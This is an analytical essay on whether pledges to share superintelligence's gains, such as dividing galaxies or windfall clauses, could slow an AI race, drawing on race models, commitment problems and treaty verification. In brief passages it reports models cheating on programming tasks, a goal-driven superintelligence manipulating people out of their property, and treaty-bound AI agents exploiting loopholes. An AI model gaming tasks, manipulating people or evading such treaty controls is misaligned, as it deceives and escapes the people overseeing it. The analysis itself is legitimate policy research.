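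The United States and China are unlikely to make the trade with each other, because their governments want much the same things. Both want security and influence on Earth and in nearby space, and neither has shown much interest in other galaxies. Shulman remarks that human societies discount the future heavily. A government that valued each year 1% less than the year before would value a benefit 2,300 years away at less than a ten-billionth of the same benefit today. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it would take millions of years.

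Such a government could give away all the distant galaxies and lose nothing it values, but it would also gain nothing it values by receiving them. However vast these resources are, they are so far away that a promise to share them would give it little reason to compromise. The trade needs a recipient who cares about what happens millions of years from now. Today that is more likely to be a philanthropist, a religious or moral movement, or perhaps an AI system than a state.

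Attitudes to the future could change. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who expect to live extremely long lives, thanks to technology that superintelligence might soon deliver, have a reason to care about distant benefits they might live to enjoy. Shulman adds that an intelligence explosion would compress centuries of change into a few years, so problems that look long-term would arise within the period people pay attention to. His argument applies to the solar system, where machines could be at work within decades, but less to other galaxies, because no technology can reach them faster than light.

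### Values that cannot share

Trading near resources for distant ones fails when both sides want the same thing. Offering each side billions of galaxies would not settle whether Taipei or Beijing should govern Taiwan. It also would not settle who should control the solar collectors around the Sun if each government believed that whoever controlled them would rule the other.

Two groups that both want the distant galaxies may gain nothing from trade, even if they agree on nearly everything. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" and imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but either of them could strike a better deal with her. They could offer her the places she wants to protect, but the same temple can't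 be devoted exclusively to both gods.

A single use of resources can sometimes serve two values. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. Each group would then get most of what it wants from all of the resources, not just its half. Forethought doubts that this would often work for linear values, because the best use of a galaxy on each view is likely to be very specific. If making people wise used up half of the energy that could have made them blissful, combining the goals would be no better than dividing the galaxies.

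A different kind of conflict arises when one side wants to stop what the other does with its share. Tomasik gives the example of deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who care about the suffering of the animals in it. If each group got half of the available planets, animals would still suffer on the deep ecologists' half, which the welfarists would want to prevent.

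Whether two sides can still reach a deal depends on how much each cares about the disputed practice. Suppose each side has 10 billion galaxies and one allows something cruel in its half. If that side considers giving up the practice as bad as losing 1% of its galaxies, an extra 100 million galaxies would compensate it. The objecting side might gladly give twice that. Forethought hopes for bargains like this over digital minds, with a minority that cares about their welfare offering resources to an indifferent majority in exchange for treating them well. But if the other side wants its galaxies for the sake of the cruelty, nothing the objecting side could offer from its own half would be enough.

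A government could also block a harmless trade by passing a law. If a majority decided how everyone might use space, it could forbid something it merely found strange and wipe out nearly all the value that a minority saw in the future. Dividing the galaxies would protect the minority only if each owner could decide how to use their share.

The size of the universe makes compromise harder to accept for people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. Conceding even a hundredth of 1% of the cosmic endowment would give away two million galaxies. If their owner filled them with suffering, the total could far exceed all the suffering that has ever happened on Earth. Such people would care much less about their own share than about a rule against creating such suffering in anyone's share. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that most parties could accept such a rule, because humanity can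 thrive without creating lives of extreme misery, and on many moral views besides utilitarianism, avoiding them is extremely important.

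## Whether sharing the gains would slow a race

Two governments could sign a sharing deal that suits them both and still race as fast as before. The deal makes the race safer only if it reduces what each side can gain by taking risks. How much it does so depends on how the two sides value resources and whether they are racing for resources at all.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

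A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

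Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is 10, two teams typically differ by about three points, and a team gains only one point by abandoning every precaution, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins, though it often does when µ is 1 or less.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Teams might get there by a ratchet, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. Where they end up depends on what they know:

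- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

In all three cases, safety stops at 1 if the formula gives a larger number.

The first formula comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against the loss. If a team lowers s by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own safe victory and a rival's. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra point of risk. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ equals 1/n. For two teams with full enmity and a µ of 1, s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster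 half the time. With five teams, that rises to 80%.

When capabilities are public, the leader needs to take only enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader has safety level s and a lead of Δ, the runner-up could draw level by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses, so drawing level isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

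When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they rarely win and so rarely suffer the consequences.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with a µ of 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
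| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. The danger is also lower when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win.

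Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't mention dividing the winnings, but it would clearly fit in their model as another way to reduce enmity.

### A pledge as a cut in enmity

A sharing pledge raises the loser's payoff and lowers the winner's, so it reduces enmity. In Forethought's figures, the winner takes 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps one. Suppose each government promises the loser a tenth, leaving the winner with 9,000 and the loser with 1,000, and suppose extinction is exactly as bad as losing everything.

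With logarithmic utility, sharing shrinks the gap between winning and losing by 76%, from 4 to 0.95, because raising the loser's share from one unit to 1,000 covers three of the four orders of magnitude between one and 10,000. The gap shrinks by only 36% with square-root utility and 20% with linear utility.

These gaps determine how much risk is worth taking. Without a pledge, a government with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning has an average outcome of 2. An extra percentage point of disaster risk lowers that by 1%, or 0.02, while an extra point of winning chance raises it by 1% of the gap, or 0.04. The government will therefore accept a point of disaster risk if it gains more than half a point of winning chance. With the pledge, its average outcome is about 3.48 and the gap is 0.95, so it will accept a point of disaster risk only if it gains more than 3.6 points of winning chance.

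The table gives the same calculation for the other kinds of utility. Its last two columns show the results of applying the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to the resulting enmities, again for two teams and a µ of 1.

| Values | Enmity | Points of winning chance that justify one point of disaster risk | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all |
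|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a pledge | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Linear, 10% pledge | 0.89 | 0.6 | 44% | 63% |
| Square root, 10% pledge | 0.67 | 1.0 | 26% | 52% |
| Logarithmic, 10% pledge | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0% | 22% |

Pledges can still reduce enmity when utility is closer to linear, but they must be larger. To halve enmity, a government must promise 1% of the total if both sides have logarithmic utility, about a fifth if they have square-root utility, and a third if they have linear utility. An even split eliminates enmity in every case, although a government with linear utility that expected to win would not agree to one.

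Many people would consider extinction much worse than losing. If extinction is as far below total defeat as total victory is above total defeat, a government with logarithmic utility and no pledge already demands 1.5 percentage points of winning chance for each point of extinction risk. The pledge raises that to 7.8, so it multiplies caution by about the same factor for leaders who already fear disaster as for those who fear it less.

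The last column shows a drawback that advocates of sharing rarely discuss. A pledge is hard to enforce unless each side can see what the other has, and in this model that knowledge makes racers more reckless. Two governments with square-root utility that signed a 10% pledge and opened their laboratories to each other's inspectors would face a 52% chance of disaster, slightly higher than if they had raced with no pledge and no knowledge of what the other had. To make the race safer, inspections would also have to limit what the racers did.

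### Companies that give the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds a simplified windfall clause to the same model. The winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Firms may prefer their own profits to those causes, so the model includes a donation enmity, d. If d is 0.4, a firm considers giving the whole prize to the causes 40% as bad as a disaster.

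Apart from its effect on enmity, the clause multiplies the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor, 1 − τd, so the lower value of the prize doesn't change how anyone behaves. The clause changes behaviour by reducing enmity to (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) of its previous level, because the firms now compete for only the part of the prize that the winner keeps.

Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, and all capabilities are public once the race begins. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23%. Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company earning a fifth of world product would give away about a third of its profits. If d is 0.4, a donation of that size would lower the risk to 18%.

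The firms would have to promise the entire prize before the race starts to guarantee complete safety whatever their capabilities turn out to be. Bova and colleagues find that both firms would still gain by signing if d were no more than about 0.4. A firm's expected payoff from the unregulated race is about 0.58, but if it signs, it gets 0.6 for certain because neither firm has any reason left to cut corners.

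Bova and colleagues find that firms will give up more to make a race safe when the race is more dangerous. If there are more competitors, greater enmity or a lower µ, firms will sign even if they like the causes less. In some races, a firm would sign even though it would rather see a rival win than see the prize go to the causes.

The model also bears on Forethought's argument for dividing resources early. Suppose firms decide on a clause only after they know who is ahead. A leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.4 gains most from the weakest clause that makes full safety worthwhile. If d is 0.3, that clause takes 68% of the prize and doubles the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. Firms therefore don't need to promise everything, and agreement is often easier than it would be before the race. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing by signing,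 which fits Forethought's finding that little is left to bargain over once one side is nearly certain to win.

Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is credible, since firms seldom want to abandon it when they learn their positions. This conclusion covers only the race, not whether the winner would pay afterwards. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so one holdout could block it.

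In this model, the prize goes to causes rather than to the losing firm. Governments that disliked enriching each other could do the same by promising part of space to a purpose both approved of.

### When losers fear domination

A pledge to share the cosmic endowment would make losing a race easier to accept only for a government that fears ending up poor. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states care most about survival, a view that scholars of international relations call defensive realism. Such a state considers being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction.

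In the paper's example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or dominate the United States. Both outcomes are equally bad for the United States, so it builds. Suppose China promises the United States a fifth of the universe if China wins. If the United States cares only about survival, holding back still carries a 20% chance of the worst outcome, so it still builds.

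Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also trace the danger to the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. They warn that officials who share the attitude of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Those officials have an enmity above 1, the case that Armstrong and colleagues set aside.

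A lead in AI may not give a state a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. But a state that wrongly fears a first strike may still start a war. AI also makes the balance of power hard to judge, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles.

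A rough calculation shows how much this weakens a pledge. Suppose a quarter of what a government wants is wealth, valued logarithmically, and the rest is security, which only the winner gets. Without a pledge, the government would accept one percentage point of disaster risk for a 0.5-point increase in its chance of winning. A 10% pledge raises the increase it would require to about 0.7 points. With the same pledge, it would require 1.1 points if it valued wealth and security equally, and 3.6 if it cared only about wealth.

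A promise to respect the loser's borders and system of government would address the relevant fear. But the loser would depend on the winner keeping that promise from the moment the race ended, and could not defend itself if the winner broke it.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues for mutual restraint without relying on a shared prize. It claims that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

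With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If racing alone paid 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% sure. A sharing pledge lowers the payoff from racing alone, and inspections raise each side's confidence that the other has stopped. Either could lead states to hold back instead of racing, and neither undermines the other.

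Rendall and colleagues see sharing safety research as more promising than most treaties. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety solutions. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, shared safety research means precautions slow a team down less, so the team gains less by skipping them. States can also share this research without trusting what a rival would do after winning.

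They also doubt that a race has started. In their view, China is not clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. If that is right, a one-sided American pledge might do more by keeping China from starting to race than by slowing it down later.

### Limits that each side can check

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a choice between pausing and racing. One of its variables, the winner's advantage W, is close to enmity. W is 1 if the loser of a safe race gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner. The model doesn't include a sharing pledge, but W would represent one.

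The other important variable is C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be. If C is 1, a catastrophe is as far below total defeat as total victory is above it. The table shows how large C must be for a state to prefer pausing, provided its rival pauses too. The calculations use the paper's formulas and its lower setting for technological uncertainty. The last row uses the level of enmity that remains after a 10% pledge if utility is logarithmic.

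| Winner's advantage | Two level states | A state well behind its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.24 | Any cost | 0.1 |

The state that is behind is the most tempted to cut corners. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this "Subversion" when the leader is cautious and the laggard is desperate. A believable pledge reduces the temptation more for a laggard than for states that are level, since the laggard is most likely to need its share.

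The figures in the last row are a best case, because W in the model also covers hostility and how quickly victory turns into military power, and a promise of galaxies would change neither. Even with W at 0.24, two level states would both want to race if they expected the other to, unless C was above about 1.4. Without a pledge, C would have to be above 8.9. So a generous pledge would make a pause much easier to agree on, but each side would still need to know that the other had stopped.

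The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that relies almost entirely on such checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs, track the chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Countries could still use existing, safe AI applications. They would join to avoid a catastrophe, and promising them a share of the gains from superintelligence would make little sense in a treaty meant to stop anyone from building it.

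The controls in *AI 2040* are meant to slow the race for about a decade, not stop it. Astral Codex Ten describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning that each side should be better off signing even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They would then use sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres to find existing chips, 98.5% of which the AI Futures Project estimates they could locate. All of these would go into licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect with monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop.

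Plan A makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice*'s model, more information and more teams usually increase the danger. But the model's teams can choose any level of safety. Plan A takes that choice away with a joint ceiling on capabilities, and it includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to the computers any cheat would depend on.

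The limits would not hold forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms will also improve until someone could train a dangerous AI on a few scattered machines. The plan therefore gives the two countries a decade or two to make superintelligence safe.

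Sharing has a minor role in this design, as a reward for other countries that follow the rules, and nobody divides space until the end. But a division agreed in advance could make the limits easier to enforce. Suppose, using Forethought's logarithmic figures, that a state that cheats successfully wins everything, which is worth 4, and one that gets caught ends up with a single unit, which is worth 0. If the two sides expect an even-odds contest once the limits end, obeying the rules is worth 2, so a state does better by cheating if its chance of success is above 50%. If they have already agreed on an even split, obeying is worth 3.7, and the chance of success has to be above 92%. Inspectors could then deter cheating by catching about one cheat in thirteen, instead of half.

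With linear values, agreeing on the split doesn't change that calculation, and inspectors would still need to catch half the cheats. Limits therefore have to be strictest for the governments and movements that sharing satisfies least.

### Racing for a better share

A promised share can slow a race only if racing doesn't change the share. If the parties expect power to determine the shares, as Tomasik thinks it must, they have a reason to compete for power. The Space Governance Supplement to *AI 2040* warns about this danger.

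The size of the problem depends on the kind of deal and on the governments' values. Suppose a government with an even chance of winning can raise that chance by one percentage point. The table compares what that point is worth under four arrangements, as a percentage of its value without a deal. For shares set by power, it assumes that the two sides use Nash's rule after the extra point has improved one side's bargaining position.

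| Arrangement | Logarithmic values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed 10% for the loser | 24% | 80% |
| Shares set later, by power | 20% | 100% |
| Fixed even split | 0% | 0% |

For a government with logarithmic utility, the prospect of a later bargain removes most of the incentive to race, about as much as a fixed 10% pledge does, because it takes away the threat of total defeat, which was most of what made a lead valuable. This result is better than the supplement's warning suggests. For a government with linear values, dividing the universe according to power leaves the incentive to race unchanged, since each extra point of power brings an extra point of the universe.

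The two sides could also use a rule that rewards strength less. If each took its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus, an extra percentage point in the chance of winning would be worth only about 2% of its original value at even odds. It would be worth about 14% to a government with an 80% chance of winning, so a favourite would still gain something by pulling further ahead.

The remaining incentive to race is still dangerous. If both governments cut corners to strengthen their positions and succeed equally, they will divide space as they would have anyway, but with a greater chance of disaster.

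Governments as well as AI laboratories would have reason to compete for position. The notes to Forethought's podcast episode on American launch capacity list the advantages of moving into space first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure and the use of material already in space. They also discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" behind it, and suggest that the American lead could shape a bargain with China even if no space race happens. A government that expected such a bargain would have a reason to build rockets and occupy orbits just to improve its claim.

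Something similar happened at the end of the Korean War, when negotiators agreed that the line between the two sides would follow the front at the time of the armistice. Both armies kept fighting for hills of little military value while the talks dragged on, and Chinese forces began their last offensive on 13 July 1953, two weeks before the armistice.

Once the parties have signed a fixed division, nothing either side does can increase its share under the agreement. But the balance of power may later shift far from the one the terms reflect, and a government that has become much stronger will be tempted to break them. Fixing the shares also doesn't prevent a scramble before signing, when each side will want to look as strong as it can.

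Negotiators can discourage that scramble by basing the shares on a date that has already passed. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set most countries' targets relative to their 1990 emissions, so no government could get a more generous target by polluting more during the talks. Governments dividing space could base the shares on population or economic output in an earlier year.

The United States and China would then argue about which measure to use to divide the gains. A split based on 2025 output would give the United States about 60% and China 40%, while one based on population would give the United States about 20% and China 80%. According to Forethought's model, both governments would prefer either split to racing if each had an even chance of winning. Neither could increase its share by racing for another month.

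## Whether the losing side could believe the pledge

A fixed division of space removes the reason to race only if each side expects to receive its share after losing. The commitment problem gives each side reason to doubt this, because no court or police force will be strong enough to make the winner hand over the loser's share.

### Why a winner might break its word

James Fearon, the political scientist whose work Tomasik used to explain compromise, described the problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which asks why states sometimes fight even though a settlement would suit them both better. One of his answers is that a state losing ground to a rival may be offered generous terms now, but the rival can demand new ones once it is stronger. The weakening state may therefore attack first, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

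Robert Powell took this further in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several of the ways that wars start. Bargaining breaks down when the coming shift is larger than anything the rising state can hand over beforehand.

For example, two states dispute an income worth 100 units in total, of which 5 will arrive this year. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning and would bear costs of 10, so a war is worth 40 to each. Next year one of them will be strong enough to win for certain. It promises its rival half of the income, worth 50, but next year it can keep whatever it has not yet paid. The weaker state can therefore count on 5 units at most, so it does better to fight now.

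An AI race could shift power completely within months, and nobody can hand over a galaxy in advance. Forethought also points out that sanctions and a bad reputation, which give states a reason to keep agreements today, would not matter to a power that could dominate everyone else. A government that doubts the promise may not start a war, but it has strong reason to race harder or sabotage its rival's project.

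Fearon also discussed disputes over things that make their owner more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Solar collectors around the Sun would also make their owner more powerful, so a government that gave them up in return for a promise of distant galaxies would be weaker when the promise fell due.

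### Whether anyone's property would survive

Some writers doubt that ownership of any kind would last. *On owning galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, criticises people who expect to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only as long as somebody powerful enforces them, and gives the example of the Spanish taking the Aztecs' gold. It also argues that a chief executive who had a superintelligence loyal to him personally would not resign just because the board had the legal right to remove him.

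A superintelligence with its own goals would have even less reason to hand the universe to the people who built it. Even if it nominally respected contracts, it could talk people into signing their property away. Several AIs might recognise one another's claims, as countries do because war is often worse for them, but humans would not be parties to their agreements. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky, who compares a human property claim to an index card written in crayon and waved at the sea.

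Scott Alexander, whom the essay criticises, argued in the comments that the survival of property was one possible outcome among many. He thinks AI companies will probably keep training their systems to follow a written specification that tells them to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. A chief executive who wanted to replace the specification with his own wishes would need many employees to cooperate or fail to notice, and safety staff have often quit in protest over much less. If the specification held, governments and markets could continue into the new era, partly because nobody would have time to replace them.

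Other commenters replied that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed their specifications deeply. One asked whether a whole company might find it easier than a lone executive to turn its AI against the rest of the world. That question matters even more for a country, because an AI that obeys national law will respect a foreign government's claim to galaxies only while the law recognizes that claim, and the winning government can change the law openly.

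Some of these doubts do not weaken a pledge between rivals. If a hostile superintelligence takes everything, the winner gets nothing either, so losing the race makes no difference. If a benevolent one shares out the universe, the loser might receive more than the pledge offered. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, from Astral Codex Ten, considers AIs that might level out inequality at once, or let rich people enjoy their status for a generation or two first. The essay is not optimistic about this outcome, because companies would have to tell the AIs to use their own moral judgement. The loser's main worry is a superintelligence that obeys the winner.

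### What the winner would gain by cheating

The usual reply to the sceptics is that the winner would give up little by keeping its promise, but this depends on the winner's values. On Forethought's figures, a winner with logarithmic values that also kept the loser's tenth would raise its utility from 3.95 to 4, a gain of about 1%. A winner with linear values would gain 10% of the value of the whole endowment by breaking the pledge.

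A winner with logarithmic values would still gain 1% by breaking the promise, so it needs some reason to keep it, but a weak reason is enough. Breaking the promise might carry a small risk of losing everything, for instance because soldiers mutiny or some of the loser's weapons survive. A winner with logarithmic values should keep the promise if that risk is above 1.1%, whereas one with linear values would accept a risk of up to 10%. Pride, conscience or a constitution that protects treaties would also outweigh a 1% gain more easily than a 10% gain.

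How far the loser should believe the promise depends on who wins and what they want, and neither is easy to predict. The race may favour whoever wants the prize most, since that side has the strongest reason to take shortcuts. Idealists who want to fill the universe with happy lives are not obviously safer partners than people who want monuments to themselves, because the idealists might decide that the lives a tenth of the endowment could support matter more than keeping a promise.

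The winner's values could also change after it wins. The government described earlier, with its faint linear preference, would gain about 1% by breaking a 10% pledge if 10,000 units were at stake, but nearly 10% if a trillion were. A leader could sign in good faith and not realize how much they would have to give up until it was time to share.

### A promise believed half the time

A pledge can slow a race even if the losing side is not sure of receiving its share. With logarithmic values, a 10% pledge that is certain to be kept shrinks the gap between winning and losing by 76%. If there is only a 50% chance that the winner will keep the pledge, the expected gap shrinks by 38%, and with a 10% chance it shrinks by about 8%.

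The table applies the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to these pledges, with two teams, a µ of 1 and a disaster that is no worse than losing.

| Chance that the winner pays | Reduction in the gap between winning and losing | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 0% | 22% |
| 50% | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 8% | 46% | 64% |
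| 0% | 0% | 50% | 67% |

If each side's utility is logarithmic in its share, making a promise more believable can be better than making it bigger. A guaranteed 1% share closes half of the utility gap between winning and losing, as much as an even split does if each side thinks the split has a 50% chance of being honored. The smaller promise is also easier to believe, because a winner would gain about 70 times as much utility by breaking the even split as by breaking the 1% pledge. Two governments that care mainly about avoiding ruin might therefore do well to start with a small share and focus on guaranteeing it.

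The comparison reverses for governments with linear values. A guaranteed 1% share closes only 2% of the gap, so they need a large promise. But large promises are also the ones a winner with linear values would most want to break.

Asking a rival to drop out of the race requires far more trust. A government with an even chance of winning values the race at 2 on Forethought's scale. If it drops out for a promised tenth of the endowment, it gets a utility of 3 if the winner keeps the promise and 0 if not, so it should agree only if it thinks the chance of the promise being kept is above two-thirds. A promised half would lower that threshold to 54%. A government with a 20% chance of winning could accept a tenth if it thought the chance was above 27%. So the side that is losing can accept much weaker guarantees than the side that is level.

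### Growing in step

In Powell's terms, Forethought's plan for proportional growth replaces one enormous shift in power with many small ones, and both sides can respond to each one before the next.

If each power has 10 units of resources now and is to end up with 5,000, each must double its resources about nine times. Suppose one secretly doubles twice as fast as agreed. By the time the honest side has doubled once, the cheat is twice as strong, and after a little more than three doublings it is ten times as strong. If each agreed doubling takes a year, the honest side has over three years to notice and retaliate before the gap grows that large. If AI shortens each doubling to a month, the honest side has about 100 days.

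Cheating could be hard to detect. Forethought concedes that a country might secretly amass the technologies it needs to break away. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country or company could pass off the first stages of a swarm of solar collectors as asteroid mining. The collectors would be only millimetres thick, so telescopes on Earth would struggle to see them edge-on, and the Sun would hide any on the far side of the solar system. The essay gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could do this, and even then only briefly.

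A short head start might be enough for one side to pull far ahead. In the essay's example, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in the first four years. A rival that noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match the first mover's initial $500 million. Dividing the Sun's light in advance would not solve this, because one side could move its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the other's.

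One commenter found the idea of a secret swarm implausible because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. That is a good reason to worry less about secret factories in space in the next few years, but it is less reassuring about algorithms, which a small team can improve without building anything.

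Retaliation also deters cheating only if the cheat will still have something to lose. If both sides know which round of growth will be the last, neither has a reason to keep the pledge in that round, because no punishment can follow. Each then expects the other to cheat at the end and has less reason to keep the pledge in the round before. Space helps with this problem because growth there has no obvious last round. But a side that expects to become unbeatable knows when its rival will no longer be able to retaliate.

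### Threats that the loser keeps

A government could instead keep some way of hurting its rival. Forethought suggests that both sides might agree to leave their AI capabilities open to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences. Either side would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worth the risk.

Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They think such a standoff stays stable only while each country can see and damage the others' projects. Security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for a rival government to watch and interfere. This balance is plausible now, when training a leading model takes many thousands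 of advanced chips, but it may not last. Their list of things researchers still need to look for includes credible ways to share benefits and renounce aggression.

*AI 2040* contains a detailed version of mutual vulnerability. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China builds its own in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that if the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could capture them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of computers, whose relative sizes reflected the balance of power before the deal. In 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan includes kill switches that would let each side shut down the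 other's new computers.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that data centres near a rival's border could make a crisis worse. Missiles in submarines survive a first strike, so their owners can wait. The data centres would not survive one, so in a false alarm each side might rush to seize or destroy them before losing the chance.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that nobody would know when to carry out the threat. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know that it can, but experts would disagree about whether a new training method was a breach. A country might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to any breach. For example, if China's economy depended less on advanced chips than America's, China might gain by wrecking both countries' data centres. The critic also complains that the plan gives the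 two governments no procedure for settling a dispute before one of them carries out the threat. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even improvising case by case would be better than the present situation.

These threats protect a sharing pledge mostly by preventing anyone from winning. After one side has won, the loser's power to retaliate matters only if some of it survives. Against a winner with logarithmic values, a few hidden missiles might protect a promised tenth if they threatened everything the winner owned and had more than a 1.1% chance of getting through. But a loser that fired them would probably destroy itself by doing so, so the winner might not believe the threat.

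### AI systems bound by the treaty

An AI that retaliates automatically would make such a threat easier to believe, but Forethought sees the same weakness in AI enforcement as in balanced growth. A government might build a system that reliably detects and punishes the government's own cheating, but its rival would have to verify this. Inspecting a copy of the software would not be enough, because the rival would also need to know that the same software is actually running and that nothing else can switch it off.

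The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* considers a different approach, in which the AI agents that carry out a state's business would comply with its treaties. If most soldiers and officials were AIs of this kind, a government that wanted to break a treaty might find nobody to do it. The paper identifies serious obstacles. Checking how a state directs its agents would require monitoring much of what the state does, and the agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, with or without orders. The paper also lists the continued enforcement of promises to share AI's benefits as a problem that would remain.

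A pledge would be easier for machines to enforce if it required the winner to leave certain regions alone rather than to make deliveries. A machine soldier that follows the treaty can refuse an order to seize the loser's galaxy, but giving the loser a tenth of everything the winner produces would require a great many agents to act correctly for a very long time. The wording would still matter, because a treaty that promised the loser a tenth of the galaxies could leave it with two billion dwarf galaxies without any agent violating the text.

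A state could also escape the treaty's rules by replacing its AIs with new ones trained without them, so inspectors would have to watch every later training run as well as the AIs already in service.

### An enforcer that both sides build

A joint enforcer would be a kind of world police force, which governments have never managed to create. One reason, according to Forethought, is that an enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing anyone could capture. Forethought thinks AI might remove that obstacle, because the two sides could jointly design the enforcer's motives and check that nobody had tampered with them.

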